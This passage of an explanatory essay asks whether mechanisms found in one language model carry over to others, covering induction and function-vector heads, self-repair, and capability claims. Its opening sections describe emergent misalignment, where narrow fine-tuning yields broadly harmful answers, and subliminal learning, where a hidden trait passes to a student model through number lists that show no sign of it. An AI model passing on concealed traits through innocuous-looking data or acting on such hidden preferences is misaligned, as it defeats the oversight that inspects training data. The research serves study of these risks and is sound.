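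The same work describes two ablation experiments on a fine-tuned model that gave harmful answers 17% of the time. Removing the direction from the activations at every layer reduced this to 0.25%. Removing it only from what fine-tuning had added reduced it to 13%. The behaviour therefore depends on the direction, but fine-tuning seems to produce most of it indirectly, through the base model's weights. This is a reason to expect the effect to depend on the base model.

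OpenAI's 2025 study of the phenomenon in GPT-4o linked it to features for personas, the types of character that the model can take on. GPT-4o doesn't descend from the open models above, so the study adds evidence that narrow harmful training can have broad effects in unrelated models. The similar behaviour doesn't show that the persona features have the same role as the direction in the open models.

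### Subliminal learning

A strange result that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 gives a sharper test of common ancestry. They found that a model can pass on a preference through data that has no visible connection with it, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love cats.
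2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. When the teacher and student started from different initial weights, the student mostly didn't pick up the preference.

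They also proved a theorem to explain the difference. Under suitable conditions, a student that learns to imitate any output of the teacher moves towards the teacher in the space of parameters, provided that both began with the same ones. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), let the teacher's parameters be

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta\theta_T,$$

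where $\theta_0$ is the common starting point, $\Delta\theta_T$ the direction in which the teacher has moved (with length 1) and $\varepsilon$ the distance. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a training step $\delta\theta$ changes its squared distance from the teacher by

$$\|\delta\theta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta\theta_T.$$

If the step is small enough and points even slightly in the teacher's direction, the second term is larger than the first, and the student gets closer.

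A simple case shows why the step should point that way. Let the matrix $G$ describe how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon\,G\Delta\theta_T$. A small step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference is $\delta\theta = \eta\varepsilon\,G^{\top}G\,\Delta\theta_T$, which gives

$$\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta\theta_T = \eta\varepsilon\,\|G\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

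This can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. The calculation fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats, and its $G$ is different too. Even if both models start from the same parameters, the result covers only small steps and doesn't establish how much of the preference the student will acquire.

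Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to activations. The instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, which makes the teacher favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes its numbers. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers, and that vector makes the student favour cats too. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the student picked up almost no preference.

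The side effect on numbers seems to come from accidental connections particular to each network. In one test, steering vectors from the model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a steered Qwen had written. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the effect stronger. Accidental connections would explain this result, because the noise adds the same new ones to both networks.

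The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small, restricted correction to them. At one of the better correction sizes, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the default system prompt it had seen during training, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they adjusted all the weights. A failed transfer between two models may therefore be due to the fine-tuning or prompt settings rather than a lack of common ancestry.

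### Which part of the ancestry matters

In the original experiments, a model from a different starting point usually differed in many other ways. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these differences separately. They compared each student's preference for the animal with the preferences of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The middle column below gives the share of students with a stronger preference than every control. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

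| Teacher and student (Pythia-160M unless stated) | Stronger than every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

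In every row, transfer occurred far more often than by chance, so it doesn't strictly require a common starting point. But the effect is much smaller without a common trained model. The random starting parameters seem to matter less than the theorem might suggest. In OLMo models, sharing them but not the training text gave an increase of 2.1 points, sharing the text but not the starting parameters gave 3.4, and sharing the finished base model gave 9.6.

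Part of the signal was simply how often each number occurred. When the team replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% did in OLMo. A student might well pick up such frequencies without having the teacher's accidental connections. Tang and colleagues also got the effect when they adjusted all the weights of Pythia-160M, contrary to what Nief's team found in other models. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at language, so ordinary fine-tuning may transfer less.

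A shared base model seems to matter less when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. The animal preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs from the same base had no consistent advantage. This is less surprising, because those probabilities include the animal's own. But it means models can inherit traits from a common teacher even if their weights are unrelated.

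The team also found that published accounts of how models are related can be wrong. Three Pythia models that were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M in their starting parameters had been reset to its parameters after the first step. And when the team retrained Pythia-160M with its original seed, data order and software, but on eight processors instead of 32, preferences passed between the copy and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders. Using the same seed, data order and software evidently doesn't guarantee nearly the same network. A diagram of how models come about may also need a variable for hardware.

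### Why ten relatives are not ten replications

A study of ten fine-tuned versions of one base model looks like a finding with nine replications. How much it is really worth depends on how alike the versions are compared with models from other bases. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between base models, $n$ versions of a single base tell us as much about the general average as

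$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models.

The following numbers are invented. Researchers ablate the most important head for a task in ten versions of one base model and measure the loss of accuracy. The standard deviation is 0.09 between base models and 0.03 between versions of the same base. Then

$$\rho = \frac{0.09^2}{0.09^2+0.03^2} = 0.9, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.9} \approx 1.1.$$

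The ten models provide little more information than one. If the researchers treat them as independent, they will report a standard error of $0.03/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.009$, while the true figure is about 0.09. They can't detect this underestimate from their own data. Using two models from different bases would reduce the standard error to 0.067.

The same ten models are an excellent sample for predicting the result of an eleventh version of the same base model. That result should differ from their average by about 0.03, whereas the result for a model from a new base would typically differ by 0.13. Prakash and colleagues' four models are therefore good evidence about other fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, but they count as roughly one model for a question about other base models.

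Different base models aren't fully independent either. The Mamba and Pythia models whose features looked similar were trained on the same dataset. Vicuna was fine-tuned from Llama on conversations users had with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's outputs shaped it too. Google trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to match the probabilities of a larger model. Son and colleagues and Bello and colleagues both used this pair to argue that models of different sizes share features, and some of the agreement they found may come from that training.

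Nobody has measured $\rho$ for shared data or a shared teacher, and it probably differs between mechanisms. Researchers could estimate it for a particular effect by repeating one intervention in several versions of each of several base models, choosing base models that share as little data and as few teachers as possible. Testing two versions of each of five base models would take as many experiments as the invented study above, but with that study's numbers, the standard error would be 0.04 instead of 0.09.

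## From a shared mechanism to a claim about capability

People who ask about a target model usually want to know what it can do. Sharing a mechanism with a studied model seems to answer this, but the inference takes several steps:

1. In the studied model, mechanism M produces success at task T.
2. The target model has M.
3. M is active in the target under the conditions of interest.
4. Nothing in the target overrides M or replaces it.
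5. Therefore the target can do T.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ sure that all four are true. If a premise is false, the target may still do T by another method, so the other 34% doesn't count against the capability. For the same reason, a failed search for M doesn't prove that the target can't do T. Someone who looked for the Clock algorithm in a Pizza network and didn't find it would be wrong to conclude that the network can't add.

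A target model that has M may still fail at T if a later component cancels M's output. If another mechanism has replaced M, the target still succeeds at T, but a developer cannot remove the capability by ablating M.

### What it is to have a capability

The conclusion depends on what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Trying, in their sense, doesn't require intentions. A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output.

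They suggest a behavioural test for this. After a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, the tester changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then rewords the question, which should not. A model instructed to output 57 for every question would fail the first check, even though its original answer was right.

A model has the capability if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across many questions, whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin even include the tokeniser, because they define a model as its architecture and parameters alone.

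A benchmark score comes from one fixed set of questions, usually asked under one set of conditions, so it can understate or overstate a model's capability. An awkward prompt can hide a skill. A model can also score well without the skill being tested, just as a person could pass a test of telling Ming vases from forgeries by memorising the labels of the vases in it. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT succeeded largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

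On this account, a model can keep a capability that it never shows. Training a model to decline certain requests mostly makes it try less often, and Harding and Sharadin think that when it does try, it usually succeeds as often as before. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the general capability, but the product combining the model and filter would not. So if M is intact but inactive in everyday use, the model may still have the capability, and premise 3 matters mainly for predicting what users will see.

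The account has trouble with a model trained so that no prompt could get it to try. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, requiring that the model have a realistic chance of taking some action that would lead to success.

Other definitions refer only to performance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the probability of a correct answer reaches a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. Under both definitions, a mechanism can be evidence of a capability but is not part of what defines it.

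Harding and Sharadin give mechanisms a larger role. They concede that behaviour may leave several explanations of an output open, and that choosing between them may require interventions inside the model. This seems right, because two models with equal scores can behave differently on new questions, and their mechanisms may show which one will fail. Transcripts can also help. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), they still contain information about capability when a benchmark has become too easy to separate strong models by score. In some domains, the model's reasoning and tool use were informative, while its messages were not.

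### How an induction head completes a pattern

Induction heads are the best test of the argument from mechanism to capability, because researchers have found them in many models and have linked them to a very general skill. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what it has read in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Take a prompt of five tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
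|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | ran | and | red |

The two-step circuit works here as it did for "Ada Quill". A previous-token head records at position 2 that "red" came just before, and at position 5 the induction head uses that record to find "fox" and raise its score.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also found signs of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, an earlier head at position 5 attends to the first "red" and copies its position number, 1. The induction head shifts this number forward by one and attends to position 2.

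Both methods give the same answer, and both count as induction under the definition that Olsson and colleagues use. They show a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely. This definition makes induction heads easy to recognise in any transformer, but it doesn't specify how they work. Erasing the record at position 2 would disable the first method and leave the second intact. The target can therefore have induction heads and still respond to an intervention differently from the studied model.

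### Strong evidence in small models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in single-layer models, which can't contain the two-step circuit.

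To go beyond correlation, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into its search. Induction then needed only a single layer, and one-layer models acquired in-context learning, while deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also ablated individual heads, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads.

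The team had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

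To extend the claim to large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on continuity. Small and large models went through the same abrupt change, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same too. But they acknowledged that larger models have more heads, and that other circuits combining several heads could form during the same period and account for more of the in-context learning. With only 15 checkpoints for the large models, two changes could also seem simultaneous when they were not.

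"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports induction heads that do more than literal copying in a model with 13 billion parameters. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped classify pairs of words, such as a month and an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

Induction heads may depend on what earlier layers supply. Olsson and colleagues suggest that an induction head could match "temple" in one language with its counterpart in another if earlier layers had given both words similar representations. A small model might have an equally good induction head but lack those representations, so the head could only repeat words. Both models would have M, but only the first could use it to translate. Premise 1 should therefore state what M requires from the rest of the network,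 and premise 2 should state that the target model has those parts as well as M.

### A rival mechanism in twelve models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models, some much larger than the small models in the earlier ablations. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They also used a different measure, few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new example of a task correctly after seeing ten others in the prompt, such as words paired with their opposites.

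They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other teams had discovered earlier. The output of such a head carries a compact representation of the task, for instance "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers first average a head's activations over ordinary prompts for the task. Then they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and insert the average into the run. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

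$$S(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ the head's average activation and $y$ the right answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each score and found no overlap in seven models and 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores are related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. To prevent this, they repeated each ablation while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and compared the damage with the damage from ablating randomly chosen heads.

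They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and plotted few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks at each step. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, but with the precaution, the two had about the same effect in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, even when the top induction heads were kept. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

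The results were different for the advantage at the 500th token, a version of the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different quantities, and a finding about one doesn't transfer to the other, even within the same network.

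Induction scores were similar across the 12 models, but the importance of induction heads for few-shot accuracy fell. So a mechanism can recur in every model while contributing less and less to a capability. Someone who found induction heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and concluded that they produce its few-shot skill, as they do in a tiny model, would be wrong about the cause.

The size of this effect calls for some caution. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks but select induction heads by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, which prevents the most direct form of this bias, but the two sets of tasks were of the same general kind. A fairer comparison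 would select induction heads by their effects too. The near-zero damage from removing induction heads in larger models is still striking.

The timing of a head's appearance was a poor guide to its importance in the finished model. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, but the finished models depended mostly on function-vector heads. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case for induction heads was stronger for the moment of the abrupt change than for the end of training.

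Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. If so, a model could need induction heads to learn a skill but barely use them to perform it later. Testing this would require removing the heads during training rather than ablating them in the finished model.

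### Self-repair after ablation

All these conclusions take the damage from an ablation as a measure of importance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that measure. In its study of how language models recall facts, ablating one attention layer caused another to partly compensate for the loss.

This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spare components. After the ablation, the later layers respond differently because they receive different activations. The network's parameters stay the same, so it hasn't learned anything new.

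McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. This suggests how some of the compensation could arise. In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and a late MLP responds by subtracting 0.8. Without the head, the MLP has less to correct and subtracts nothing. The score falls by only

$$2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2,$$

although the head contributed 2.0. Normalisation can have a similar effect. A transformer rescales its final vector before it computes the scores, so when one head's contribution is missing, the others may count for more. Olsson and colleagues noted that this could hide the importance of individual heads.

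Later papers study self-repair directly, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). For the argument from mechanism to capability, self-repair means that removing a component can have a small effect for two reasons. The component may do little for the task, or it may do a lot while other parts of the model compensate for its removal.

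The second explanation could account for Yin and Steinhardt's result, because function-vector heads were still in place when they removed the induction heads and might have compensated. A general increase in spare capacity with model size can't fully explain the result, since removing function-vector heads still did great damage in large models. But function-vector heads could compensate for missing induction heads even if the reverse isn't true.

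Removing the two groups separately and then together would help show whether each compensates for the loss of the other. In a hypothetical example, a model's accuracy is 80% with both groups intact, 78% without induction heads, 60% without function-vector heads, and 30% without both. If the losses added up, accuracy without both would be 58%. The extra loss of 28 points would suggest that each group does compensate for the other. Researchers can also measure what a head adds directly to the scores while holding the later layers at their normal activations, which prevents those layers from compensating.

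Which measurement to use depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to disable a skill needs to know the damage after compensation, because that is what users will see. Someone who wants to know how the intact model does the task needs the heads' direct contribution. Neither measurement necessarily holds for another model, because the amount of compensation depends on the whole network and can differ even if the ablated heads are alike.

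### Causes of differences between models

Another way to explain benchmark results is to ask why some models score higher than others. Suppose models that do well at translation also do well at arithmetic, so a single number ranks them on both. This number does not necessarily measure the strength of a general ability inside each model that produces its answers.

Psychologists face this temptation with intelligence, which they treat as a latent variable, a quantity they infer from test scores but can't observe directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the usual statistical models show at most that differences in the latent variable between people cause differences in their scores, not that the variable causes anything within one person.

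Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test and continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This description mentions perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence isn't one of the steps. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the claim "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" compares him with other people, though it sounds like a statement about a process in his head.

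They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could, so the same variable explains differences in reach both within one person and between people. Nobody has shown such a match for intelligence. They also describe simulations in which each individual's scores over time followed a different statistical structure, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between individuals very well.

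The same can happen with language models. In this invented example, A, B and C are models trained on increasing amounts of text:

| Model | Translation score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 70 |
| C without its translation circuit | 10 | 70 |

One factor ranks the three models perfectly on both tasks. But the last row shows that C does the two tasks with separate circuits, so the factor isn't a process used in both. More training text improved each circuit separately, which caused the differences between the models.

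Conversely, a mechanism can be essential in every model and explain none of the differences between them. If all models have equally good induction heads and each would lose 20 points without them, the heads account for 20 points of every score but don't affect the ranking. An ablation study and a comparison of benchmark scores can therefore identify different causes without contradicting each other.

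Some philosophers would reject the distinction. Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject, and Borsboom responds to this argument in *What is causal about individual differences?* The disagreement matters little for predicting which of two models will score higher, but a good deal for interventions. If a general factor only summarizes differences between models, there may be nothing inside a model that one could strengthen to improve all its scores at once.

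Researchers can check this more easily in language models than in people. To test whether a statistical model of a group also holds for each person, psychologists would have to give someone the same item repeatedly and erase their memory of it each time. A language model starts every run with the same parameters and no memory of the last one. Researchers can also weaken a model, by ablation or by going back to an earlier checkpoint, and see whether it then makes the same mistakes as a model that was weaker to begin with. If it does, the factor may work like height for these models.

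### Using a mechanism to defend a test score

Developers and evaluators want to treat a score as evidence of a capability. Suppose a closed model gets 85% on few-shot questions, and its developer concludes that it learns new tasks from examples, citing the function-vector heads that researchers have found in a dozen open models. This is weak support, because the closed model may have such heads and still get its score from having seen the questions in training. Even among the open models, the heads' importance varied.

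The same score can also mean different things for different models. Borsboom and colleagues make this point about two equally intelligent people who fail the same item, one because he has trouble remembering patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining rotations. Likewise, a second model might reach 85% by recalling answers and then fail on questions written after its training. Evidence about the first model's mechanism can't justify treating the second model's score as a sign of the same skill.

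Evidence about a mechanism can still rule out rival explanations for a benchmark score. If researchers have access to the tested model, they can run the benchmark questions and swap one task for another inside it. For example, they could give it examples of opposites, followed by "hot", and replace the activations of its function-vector heads with those from a prompt about translation into French. If the answer changes from "cold" to "chaud", the model wasn't just retrieving a stored answer to that question. This result would remove one serious objection to the score, though it wouldn't prove that the model can learn any task from examples.

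Research on open models can suggest which rival explanations of a closed model's results to test from outside. Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads which pick the answer letter in Chinchilla respond partly to the letters A to D themselves. An evaluator who worries that a closed model has the same weakness could relabel the options with random letters and compare the scores. This would show whether the model's result depends on the usual labels, without requiring access to its activations.
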